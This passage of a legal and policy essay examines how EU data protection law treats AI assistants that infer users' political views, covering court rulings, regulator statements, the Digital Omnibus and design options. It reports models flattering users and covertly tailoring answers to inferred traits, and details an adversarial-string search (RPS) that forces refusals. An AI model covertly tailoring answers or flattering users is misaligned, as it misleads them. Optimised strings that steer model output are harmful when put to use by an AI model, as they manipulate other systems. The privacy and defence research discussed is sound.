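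The task force also suggested safeguards for text that companies scrape from the web. According to a summary by the law firm William Fry, a provider could define precisely what it collects, leave out certain kinds of data and certain sources, such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before and after training.

All of this protects people who wrote the training text or are mentioned in it, but does very little for the person who later uses the assistant. Even if OpenAI had anonymised every forum post before training, its model could still have learned to associate towing and church suppers with conservative views, and applied that association to the man with the horse trailer.

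In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position on AI models. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the EDPB adopted that December, accepts that legitimate interests can justify both training and operating a model. The company must show that the processing is necessary and that people's interests do not outweigh its own. The EDPB also concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A provider that claims anonymity must show that personal data from the training set is very unlikely to come out of the model, including through its answers. The opinion therefore treats outputs mainly as a way training data might leak.

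In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and two other lawyers at Bird & Bird write that organisations appreciated the EDPB's confirmation on legitimate interests but had hoped for practical solutions.

The EDPB expressly left profiling and special category data, which includes political opinions, out of its analysis. It reminded authorities to take into account the ban in Article 9, the CJEU's rule on datasets that mix sensitive and other data, and the strict test for data a person has made public, but it did not discuss how these apply to conversations with an AI assistant.

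Two passages in the opinion are still useful here. In one, the EDPB observes that AI models are usually "designed to infer" and often draw conclusions about people other than those in the training data. A chatbot's user is normally one of these other people. But the EDPB had been asked about training data, and it immediately returned to that subject.

In the other passage, the EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even if it exists only in a machine-readable form that hides the connection, because software may be able to extract it. The EDPB was writing about a model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training, but the same reasoning could extend to the numbers a model computes from a user's message, which a probe can read. That would support Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's view that silent encoding falls under the GDPR, but it would not settle whether Article 9 forbids it.

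The EDPB also said that the GDPR applies to personal data a company collects while people use a model, even if the model itself is anonymous. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rules on chats and saved notes by showing that its model contains no personal data.

### Public posts and the Cologne ruling

In June 2024, Meta announced that it would train its AI on European users' posts, but it postponed the plan after regulators objected. After the EDPB issued its opinion, Meta submitted a revised plan to the DPC. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that approves of what followed, describes the added safeguards, which included a right to object and technical measures to remove identifying details. In April 2025, Meta announced that training would start on 27 May, using adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram and their conversations with Meta's AI.

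The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, applied for an injunction against Meta but challenged only the use of public posts, so the court had no reason to rule on chats. The organisation even suggested that Meta could train on the AI conversations alone as a less intrusive alternative. For political opinions, this seems mistaken, because people tell chatbots things they would never post publicly.

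The organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or artificial data, that it had not shown that it needed every item, and that the training breached Article 9. Meta replied that no alternative would work as well for adapting its AI to regional customs, and that its safeguards protected users adequately. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May 2025, after the summary examination usual in urgent cases. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, largely because the posts were already public and users could object.

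The judges found Article 9 more difficult. They were certain that the training set would contain sensitive data, because the CJEU's test covers any data from which someone could deduce a sensitive trait. They also accepted that a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under Article 9's ban. Meta planned to remove names, email addresses and similar details, but both sides agreed that this would not make the data anonymous.

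When users posted about themselves, the court applied the exception for data manifestly made public. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports the court's reasoning that an average user must know that anyone can view such a post and find it with a search engine. This is compatible with the task force's warning because the court relied on the user's choice to post publicly, not just on the post being visible to others.

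That exception does not cover a woman's public complaint about her brother's support for a far-right party. For such data, the court relied on *GC and Others*, the CJEU's ruling on Google's search results. The court held that the ban applies only once the brother asks for the information to be removed, at least if Meta is not specifically looking for sensitive data.

The judges said the CJEU's stricter rulings did not govern this case because they concerned personalised advertising and orders for medicines. They also pointed to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EU lawmakers wanted Europe to take a leading role in AI and knew that training large models requires huge amounts of text, so the court reasoned that they would have written an exception if they had thought Article 9 made such training unlawful.

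Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable". Valentino Halim, a commercial lawyer who welcomed it as good for business, was unsure whether the CJEU would interpret the ban so narrowly. The Cologne judges were also unsure, and said that a full trial would have to consider referring the question to the CJEU.

The court's reasoning is weakest on other people's data. The brother probably doesn't know about the post, so he has no occasion to invoke Article 9, and the court acknowledged that removing data from a trained model is only partly possible. The CJEU's later ruling in *Russmedia*, which required a website to check certain advertisements before publishing them, also suggests that waiting for a complaint is not always enough. The court's best point is that Article 9, read literally, would make it almost impossible to train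 a large model on ordinary people's writing. But that could equally be a reason for lawmakers to amend the rule, as the European Commission has since proposed.

The ruling is little help to a provider whose assistant remembers its users. The judges considered only the effects of training, and noted that people could take separate action over harm from the AI's later operation. They also relied on Meta not targeting anyone. When they considered the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services, they contrasted Meta's unstructured training set with a profile that links data about the same person, which a memory feature does by design. The ruling would hardly justify a note such as "leans conservative", though a provider could still cite it to defend patterns that arise inside a model without anyone looking for them.

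### Private messages and AI agents

Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner had begun urgent proceedings to delay Meta's planned training by at least three months, but accepted much of Meta's case at the Cologne hearing. The DPC, Meta's lead authority, did not prohibit the training but asked the company to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working.

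Between 2021 and 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X over about 180 AI products, and most of these contacts ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the process, which is meant to influence a product's design before launch, as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries.

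On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced commitments from several companies that offer AI agents. These assistants carry out tasks in other services, for example by searching a user's email and drafting replies. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that the companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private messages through such tools. After lengthy discussions, they clearly committed not to do so. The DPC considers training on private communications a serious intrusion and a breach of the GDPR.

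It did not name the companies or report their arguments. The DPC's concern about third parties is largely a rebuttal to an obvious argument they could make, that users choose to connect their mailboxes and can refuse. Someone who emails a friend about a party meeting probably doesn't know that the friend's agent will read the message, and the friend cannot consent on the sender's behalf.

The DPC takes a less absolute position on special category data. It told the companies that they may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, which leaves open using it with explicit consent. Several companies have committed not to use it for training. The DPC did not explain how they will recognise it. A filter could catch "I'm a member of Sinn Féin" fairly reliably, but the CJEU's test also covers data from which someone could deduce an opinion. To catch that data, a filter would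 have to infer people's politics.

The statement concerns training only. Suppose a woman in Cork connects an agent to her mailbox, which contains a receipt for a donation to a political party. A company that made both commitments must not train its model on that receipt. The commitments do not prevent the agent from reading the receipt while it searches for a flight booking, saving a note about it, or adapting a later answer to her politics. The DPC has not approved these uses either. It and the other European authorities are still assessing other data protection issues that agents raise, and it says it will act further if necessary.

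### Guidance on inference, and why training came first

Two documents from the autumn of 2026 deal more directly with inferences about users. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, raise concerns about the accuracy and transparency of recommender systems' inferences. They also state that if a user chooses recommendations without profiling, the platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile that user. Applied to an assistant, this would mean that switching off personalisation has to end the profiling itself, not just hide its effects. But the guidelines are about online platforms, and a stand-alone chatbot is probably not one.

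The other document is a warning about the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots, issued on 1 October by the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026). Such advertising may depend on what a provider learns from its users' chats, which is close to political inference, but the warning is not a decision in a case.

None of these decisions and guidelines rules on an assistant's inferences about its own user's politics, though some authority may have received a complaint about them without publicising it. The emphasis on training still needs explaining, because the CJEU's rulings seem to cover at least a saved note about a user's politics.

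Regulators and courts have paid more attention to training than to political inference, partly because training is easier to anticipate. Meta announced when it would start training and what kinds of data it would use, which gave the Verbraucherzentrale six weeks to go to court. An assistant infers a user's politics within a single conversation, where hardly anyone can notice. Training is also hard to undo, so regulators have good reason to intervene before it starts, whereas a provider can delete a note about a user at any time.

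Training also raised the more basic legal question, because companies without a legal basis for it could not lawfully have built their assistants. Authorities wanted to settle that before turning to what assistants do with each user's data. The DPC's questions to the EDPB followed this order. Its 2026 report still reflects it, with separate sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on special category data.

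Training also affects different people, since it draws on the writing of millions who may never have used a chatbot. This makes it look more intrusive than processing a message that a user chose to type, although the user has not chosen to have an assistant guess how she votes.

Finally, the larger experiments on how assistants adapt to users' politics date only from 2026. A regulator that wanted to act now could most easily start with a saved note, because the user can request a copy of her data and attach the note to her complaint. If the provider has its European base in Ireland, the complaint will normally end up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

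## The Digital Omnibus and the attempt to narrow the rule

A regulator handling a complaint about a saved political note has to apply Article 9 as the CJEU interprets it, but lawmakers can change the article. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agree on a text. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament has not yet settled its own.

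### "Directly reveal"

A draft that leaked shortly before the Commission published its proposal would have narrowed the ban in Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a political opinion or another sensitive trait. Data that reveal such a trait only through inference would have become ordinary personal data, contrary to the CJEU's rulings in *OT* and *Meta*.

Suppose a woman spends a month reading articles about rent control on a news site and opens one party's manifesto three times. Under current law, the site's record of her visits may well count as political data, because it can reveal her opinion. The leaked draft would have excluded that record, and the site could have relied on its legitimate interests to process it.

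This change would have spared the courier and the florist, but it would also have removed protection from people who keep their politics private. Someone who told an assistant which party she supports would still have been protected. The Commission dropped the change from its published proposal, left the ban as it was, and added an exception for AI.

### The exception for leftover data

The new exception, Article 9(2)(k), covers processing "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model, and a new paragraph sets its conditions. The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), kept the Commission's wording for both.

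The provider must take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data. If it still finds such data in its training, testing or validation sets, or in the system or model, it must remove the data. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, it must instead protect the data from "being used to produce outputs" and from reaching third parties. The accompanying recital, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, gives the example of memorised data that the provider could remove only by re-engineering the model. It also rules out the exception where the provider needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

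In the Cologne case, the court let Meta train on a woman's public post about her brother's support for a far-right party, at least until he asked for its removal. Under the exception, Meta would have to try to filter out such posts before training and remove any it found, whether or not the brother complained. That would protect him slightly better than the court did, and Meta would no longer depend on a ruling about search engines.

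The governments then tightened the conditions. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, differs from the Commission's text as follows:

| | Commission's proposal | Council draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Processing when developing and operating AI | Only "incidental and residual" processing in that context |
| Sensitive data the provider finds | Remove | Erase |
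| When the provider may keep them | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort |
| Limits on data it keeps | No use in outputs, no disclosure | Also no further processing or processing for other purposes |
| Checks | None specified | Regular assessment and full documentation of the measures |

The May draft also added a sentence to the recital stating that the exception should not cover sensitive data "collected through prompts" while people use the system. The governments may have changed these passages again before agreeing on their position in October (document ST 14756/26).

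### Data that slipped in and data the system infers

A provider could argue that the exception covers political inferences about users. The article mentions the "operation" of AI as well as its development, and an assistant makes these inferences while it operates. If the provider did not intend the assistant to guess how people vote, the guess also looks incidental.

The rest of the text suggests that the exception does not cover political inferences about users. The recital describes sensitive data that "residually exist" in datasets or that a model retains, which suggests data the provider failed to filter out. The system produces a guess about a new user, so that guess was never in the dataset. According to a note from the Council of the EU's presidency, the exception should apply only where the controller does not aim to process sensitive data but some remain. Intention alone cannot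 settle whether inferences are covered, since an inference may also be an unintended by-product. The ban on using the data to produce outputs is more decisive. An assistant that adapts its explanation of a tax proposal to a user's presumed politics uses the inference to produce an output, so its provider does not meet this condition.

The exception fits silent encoding better. A provider might find a political direction in its model that it cannot remove without rebuilding the model. The Commission's text would arguably let it keep the model, as long as it effectively stopped the direction from affecting answers. This resembles the reading of Article 9 that looks at what a system does with data. The condition could be hard to meet, though, because Tam found that removing a partisan direction from Llama did not guarantee neutral answers.

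The sentence about prompts probably denies even this to chat assistants, because their internal numbers about a user come from what the user typed. A provider could reply that it "collected" only a question about a horse trailer and that its model generated the inference about the user's politics. That reply would defeat the purpose of the sentence, and it ignores the CJEU's view that the question itself may be sensitive if someone can deduce an opinion from it. But the limit appears only in the recital. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding as its articles are.

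On the best reading, the exception covers sensitive data that enter a system by accident, but not what the system infers about its users. It would therefore ease Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's dilemma for training data but not for chats.

### One memory note under three sets of rules

Suppose a user in Ireland, like the man with the horse trailer, has asked an assistant only about towing, a church supper and a Christian school. The assistant saves the note "probably conservative".

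Under current law, the note falls under Article 9, so in practice the provider needs the user's explicit consent.

Under the leaked draft, his chats would have become ordinary data as far as politics is concerned, because none of them directly reveals a political opinion. The provider could have analysed them on the basis of legitimate interests, though he could have objected. The note is a harder case, because he could have argued that it states his political leaning in plain words, and the provider that a guess does not directly reveal anything. A cautious provider could have avoided this dispute by saving "drives a pickup, organises church suppers" and letting the model infer his politics again in each chat, so the draft would have given companies a reason not to record the inference.

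Under the Council's May draft, the provider could try to rely on the new exception, but the attempt would fail. The note comes from prompts, and once the provider identifies it, the provider must erase it. The provider could hardly argue that erasing one line of text takes disproportionate effort. Even if that argument succeeded, the provider would have to keep the note from influencing any answer, and influencing answers is the only reason to save it. The provider would again need explicit consent.

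The table shows whether Article 9 would protect three possible notes as data about political opinions:

| Saved note | Current law | Leaked draft | Council draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Votes Green", as the user said | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Probably conservative", a guess | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| "Drives a pickup, organises church suppers" | Disputed | No | Disputed |

### Legitimate interest and noyb's objection

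The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. A recital lists factors to weigh, such as the benefit to society, what people reasonably expect, and whether the company offers an "unconditional right to object".

At first, member states explicitly rejected the article in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By May, the idea had returned in a recital. Under the Irish presidency, it became an article again, now numbered 88bis, in the October position.

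noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result "digital expropriation". The organisation argues that processing in the context of AI would "automatically" be lawful, because the law would assume that a company's interest overrides the user's. AI companies could then use virtually any personal data they can get, including old chats and data about people who were never their customers. noyb adds that the safeguards in the article only refer to duties and rights that the GDPR already contains.

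noyb is right about the safeguards. The ordinary right to object, in Article 21, lets a company carry on if it shows compelling legitimate grounds, so it is weaker than the unconditional right in the Commission's recital. The word "automatically" goes too far, however. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Article 88bis permits processing on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). A reference to that provision does not remove its conditions, so a company would still have to weigh its interest against the person's. Schrems makes a more defensible claim in the same statement, that companies' profits would "typically" trump privacy. The new article could well have that effect in practice, since it would tell judges that lawmakers approve of the interest on the company's side.

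For political opinions, noyb's reading has a larger gap, because Article 88bis provides a legal basis under Article 6 but no exception under Article 9. If the Council kept the sentence about prompts, the new exception would not cover political opinions in old chats either, so a company would still need another exception, such as explicit consent, to train on them.

### Certainty for developers and the objections to it

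The strongest argument for an exception is that no filter can catch all the sensitive data. In a hypothetical set of a million forum posts, 50,000 reveal a political opinion. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others leaves 5,000 political posts in the training set and discards 47,500 harmless ones. A stricter filter would discard even more harmless posts. Under the CJEU's rule on mixed data, a single remaining political post can bring the whole set under the ban. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* therefore describes AI training as conflicting directly with Article 9.

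Companies train models anyway, on a legal footing that courts have barely tested. An exception with clear duties would probably protect people better than a ban that regulators do not enforce against ordinary training. The case for Article 88bis is weaker, because the European Data Protection Board already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing and operating a model. KIberblick notes that providers often rely on this basis today and that the new article would remove the dispute about it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the whole package in similar terms, saying it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy".

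Industry groups wanted the proposal to go further. *Digital omnibus* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed it as a first step but called it largely an administrative clean-up. In June, when the governments' draft had no article on legitimate interest, FEDMA's joint industry statement *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) urged governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed.

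The data protection authorities took a middle position. In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, summarised in the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the article on legitimate interest. They wanted lawmakers, if they kept it, to clarify how companies should weigh the interests involved, and to provide a right to object and more transparency. Agence Europe describes the authorities more simply as in favour, provided there were safeguards. On sensitive data, the authorities asked for a clearer scope and strict limits. The May draft partly meets that request with the words "incidental and residual" and its sentence about prompts.

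Latvia objected in written comments to the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The objection has force. A library that digitises a century of local newspapers will also store stray facts about people's politics that it cannot filter out, but it can rely on Article 9(2)(k) only if it builds an AI system.

Campaigners won several changes. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the governments' apparent removal of amendments to core parts of the GDPR. These included changes to the definition of personal data, on which Article 9 depends. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council still backed the existing definition in October. noyb also criticises the Commission for choosing a fast-track procedure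 without a fundamental rights assessment.

### Parliament's turn

The governments took a long time to agree. Tar (2026) reports in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* that in June they pulled a draft from a meeting of their ambassadors because too few governments supported it. Ireland took over the negotiations and reached a deal four months later.

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely preserving an earlier draft's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. Neither draft binds Parliament. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, published by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

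Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission. KIberblick, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expected that position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. In December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Nordic business organisations are proposing seven further amendments.

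## Should an assistant refrain from political inference?

Companies will have to decide how their assistants treat users' politics, whatever text Parliament and the governments agree on. An assistant can refrain by keeping a political inference from other people, keeping it out of memory, declining to state it, answering without using it, or not making it at all.

Suppose the man with the horse trailer asks which news sources to follow before an election. He still hasn't mentioned a party. The assistant could suggest outlets popular with conservatives, or the same outlets it suggests to everyone else.

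### What a guess can cost the user

Most people choose who learns how they vote. The man may talk politics with his wife and never with his customers. An assistant that works out his leaning from his mentions of a truck and a church supper takes that choice away, and he cannot guard against it because he doesn't know which remarks revealed his politics.

A user loses more when the guess reaches someone with power over him. An employer that provides an assistant for its staff could look for people who seem likely to join a union, and a government could demand a list of users who seem to support the opposition. A rule against storing guesses gives only limited protection, because anyone who obtains the chats can run a model over them and make the guesses again.

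A wrong guess can do the same damage, and the user may never discover it. Loomba and Leong, two lawyers, give a harmless example in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026). A user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Once saved, the mistake affects later recommendations. The lawyers point out that the GDPR requires accurate data and gives people the right to have errors corrected. But a Democratic deacon whom an assistant treats as a Republican can use that right only if he discovers the error.

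Models often flatter users by shifting their answers towards the user's side, and a list of agreeable news outlets could make this worse over time. The man might read the outlets, pick up their phrases and use them in later questions, which would give the assistant stronger evidence of his politics. This loop is plausible but unproven, because Timoneda's conversations ran for only a few turns and Jain's students chatted for two weeks, which is too short to show it.

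### Whether knowing someone's politics makes persuasion stronger

The experiments give only limited support to another common fear, that a model can manipulate people more effectively if it knows their politics.

The best evidence for refraining from political inference comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 Americans debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent without them in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without the facts, it had no statistically significant advantage over humans. The study did not isolate the effect of political affiliation.

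Two larger experiments found much less benefit from tailoring. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people and tailored some of them to each reader's demographic and political details. The messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were not detectably more persuasive than the others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Personal information added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%.

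The larger studies deserve more weight, so tailored wording is probably a minor danger compared with training a model to persuade. But a campaign can also use political inferences to decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test. Suppose a chatbot persuades 4% of the people it talks to to vote when they otherwise wouldn't have. If it talks to 1,000 people who are evenly split between two parties, each party gains 20 votes. If it instead talks to 1,000 people whom a model has labelled as supporters of one party, and 75% of the labels are right, that party gains 30 votes and its rival 10, even if the chatbot says the same thing to everyone.

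The experiments also measured how far a model could move people towards a position the researchers had picked. They provide no evidence on whether an assistant that agrees with its users makes them surer of what they already believe.

### Reasons to let an assistant infer

Sometimes an assistant cannot understand a question without guessing. If a user writes "They keep calling us extremists, what do I say to my sister at dinner?", the answer depends on who "us" is. With a question this ambiguous, the assistant should probably ask. But people constantly leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in, and an assistant that asked about every gap would be tiresome.

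Some users also want answers that suit their politics. A conservative who is tired of news outlets treating his church as a curiosity may welcome a list of outlets that don't. This is a good reason to tailor answers on request, but a weak reason to do so silently, because he can ask for such a list in one sentence.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models lean left when users say nothing about themselves. If that lean also affects which newspapers a model recommends, giving everyone the same list would suit liberal users better than conservative ones. A provider that tells its assistant to ignore users' politics therefore has to examine the default answers too.

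That work requires knowing the politics of at least some test users, because a developer cannot otherwise tell whether conservatives get worse help than liberals. This doesn't justify labelling millions of customers, though, because the developer can test with invented users or with volunteers who state their party.

The objection that refraining makes assistants less honest is harder to answer. A company that trains its assistant never to mention politics may end up with one that still tailors its answers to the politics it infers, without saying so, as GPT-5 did with gender in its career advice. Users would then be worse off than if the assistant had told them what it was assuming.

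### Keeping the guess from others and out of memory

A rule against sharing political inferences with others protects users from employers, advertisers and governments, and users lose very little. They may see less relevant advertising, and a company that earns less from advertising may charge them more. The provider can enforce much of the rule with ordinary access controls that block others from any field containing an inference.

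Tools make the rule harder to keep. When the man asks for news sources, the assistant may search the web, and if it searches for "best conservative news sites", it passes its guess about his politics to the search company. A draft it writes for him can also reveal the guess. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a parallel case from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A user has told the model that she is pregnant, and an email it later drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. OpenAI calls the principle "contextual integrity", a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that information should travel only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. To apply the principle to politics, a provider would have to check search queries, emails and shared documents for guesses about the user's views.

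A rule against storing political inferences keeps a mistaken one from carrying over into later chats. But users who want conservative sources have to say so each time or save the preference themselves. Providers can build most of this too, and Claude's memory already excludes politics by default. For the news request, the assistant would answer without saving anything about the man's leaning, but indirect cues such as the truck and the church suppers could still stay in memory.

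### Declining to state it

Whether an assistant should state a guess depends on who is asking. If a stranger pastes in the man's posts and asks how he votes, a refusal protects the man and withholds nothing the stranger was entitled to. But refusing to tell the man himself what the assistant assumes about him only prevents him from correcting the assumption.

Developers can easily train a model to refuse, though people will find ways around the refusal. The model can also still act on a guess that it doesn't state. In the news case, an assistant that opened with "I'm assuming you'd like conservative outlets" would at least give the man a chance to object. If a provider allows its assistant to use political inferences, it should want the assistant to state them to the user.

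### Answering as if it did not know

A rule against letting political inferences change answers addresses flattery directly. The man and a user whose chats suggest that she is liberal would get the same mix of outlets, perhaps a news agency and some papers with opinion pages on both sides. He would still get conservative outlets if he asked for them.

The rule need not stop the assistant from using what the man has said, for example to recommend a farming magazine because he keeps horses. The clearest test is whether a suggestion would still make sense for a horse owner who votes Democratic. The farming magazine would, but a conservative talk show picked because horse owners tend to vote Republican would not.

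Nobody can yet guarantee this behaviour, but Timoneda's results on guns suggest that it is achievable. A provider could also withhold memory and past chats from the model when it answers political questions. This would be fairly simple to build, but it would leave cues in the current conversation, and it would need a filter to recognise political questions, some of which look like questions about schools or cars.

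This rule gives users most of what they could reasonably want from an assistant that refrains from political inference, and they lose little as long as they can ask for a particular perspective. It would be a better default than tailoring answers to users' inferred politics without telling them.

### Never forming it

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti doubt that AI and data privacy can be reconciled unless developers constrain "what these systems are allowed to learn". A model that did not infer users' political opinions could not leak, store or use such inferences, so nobody would have to trust its provider to prevent this.

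Their evidence comes from a recommender that suggests accounts to follow, where removing the political direction did little harm. Removing it from a language model risks more harm, because the model has to recognise a conservative argument to summarise, translate or rebut it. It probably uses some of the same knowledge to recognise a conservative user, and no known method removes the ability to recognise users while reliably preserving the ability to recognise arguments. So even a model that gave the man a neutral list would probably still encode his leaning.

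### Rewriting text and forcing refusals

The most ambitious recent defence against inference works on the text instead of the model. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a stranger gives someone's posts to a language model and asks for the writer's age, income or another trait. Users would apply both parts of the defence before posting.

The part called TRACE rewrites the text. A small model reads the post with a question about the trait, and the software picks out the words with the most "attention", a measure of how strongly each word feeds into the model's next output. Another model guesses the trait and explains its reasoning step by step. An anonymising model then rewrites the passages those steps depend on. The cycle runs for up to five rounds, stopping early if the guessing model's confidence drops too low or the text no longer changes. In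 one example, a fan of "Connery movies" who calls himself "a bloke in Montreal" becomes "a person in a city" who likes "famous movies", and the guess changes from male to female.

The other part, RPS, adds a short string of text that makes the model refuse. The software replaces a few pieces of the string at random, keeps any change that raises a score, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. The score is:

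J = log p(first word is "I") + 5 × log p(second word is "cannot" or "apologize")

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each word, and the second word's probability assumes that the first word is "I". The search aims for at least 80% for the first word and 55% for the second, after which the model usually goes on to refuse. The software requires access to these probabilities, so the researchers could use RPS only on open models.

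The figures below show how often the attacking model guessed a trait correctly. The ranges reflect two different anonymising models.

| Attacking model and texts | No defence | Rewriting | Rewriting and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, synthetic comments | 54% | 20–22% | Under 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic comments | 57% | 18–23% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, synthetic comments | 71% | 27–28% | Not available |
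| GPT-4o, synthetic profiles | 71% | 34–41% | Not available |

Refusals protect users less than the near-zero success rates suggest, because an attacker whose model refuses can still guess at random. When Yan and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess, the success rate rose to about 13–18%. For a trait with two equally common values, such as party among committed Democrats and Republicans, a random guess is right half the time.

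An attacker who expects the defence can also weaken it. When the researchers had GPT-4o remove odd-looking text first, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 0% to 34%. Cutting off the last few characters of the post brought Llama 2 7B back to 27%, but hardly helped Llama 3.1.

Rewriting hid some traits much better than others. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location but only from 51% to 41% for income. Location is often revealed by a few words that the software can replace, while income is revealed by many small details. The researchers did not test politics, but a party preference inferred from mentions of trucks, suppers and schools would probably be harder to hide than location, as income was.

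The defence also suits public posts better than chats. The man asking about towing two horses would get a worse answer if his question were rewritten to be about moving "a heavy load". The added string helps him even less, because it makes a model decline to state a trait without ensuring that the model has stopped encoding or using it. The researchers found that the string barely changed the meaning of the text, but this doesn't show whether an assistant would still answer ordinary questions properly.

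### Rules for customers

Developers' rules on political profiling are most explicit about how other people may use the models. OpenAI bars campaigns from using its tools to produce individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first. Campaigns also may not use the tools to work out which voter should receive which message, the selection problem in the example of the 1,000 voters. According to the help page that sets out these rules, OpenAI's usage policies also restrict evaluating or classifying people by their traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes".

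OpenAI's guidance on the EU's AI Act lists a narrower ban, on using biometric data to categorise people by political opinion. Faces and voices can be biometric data, but an ordinary typed question about a trailer is not, so this ban does not protect the man.

Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect in September 2025, likewise prohibits voter and campaign targeting. Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI is more general and forbids customers from using personal data without legally required consent.

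All these rules could stop a consultant or an employer from using a model to sort people by political party, but they do not settle what an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini should do with a guess about its own user's politics.

### Rules for the model

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company expects its model to behave. The version revised on 29 October 2026 has a new section on memories and other context. According to Cornelißen, GPT should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that GPT has misread it, or that the wrong audience will see it. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. Explicit instructions override any inferred preference. Where something is unclear or sensitive, GPT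 should disclose its assumption or ask.

For the news request, these principles favour a neutral list or a short question about what coverage the man wants. But as Cornelißen describes them, they do not single out politics, and they leave the model to judge whether a political guess is sensitive and whether it is useful enough to act on.

They also contain a tension over openness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice as telling the model to work context into its answers "silently or naturally" where possible. Cornelißen reports that GPT must answer fully and accurately if a user asks how it used context. An assistant could follow both by tailoring quietly and explaining itself on request. That is fine for a dinner recommendation but works badly for politics, because the man has no reason to ask about a tailored list that looks like any other. Even if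 he did ask, the model's account of why it chose certain outlets might not be accurate, since that account is just more generated text.

OpenAI has had a separate rule on political persuasion for longer. The October 2025 version prohibited content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups", even when users asked for it (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a 41-year-old father says he is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information on subjects he cares about and the general case for the other candidate, but not a pitch tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. A tailored news list would probably not break this rule, since it is not designed to change the user's views.

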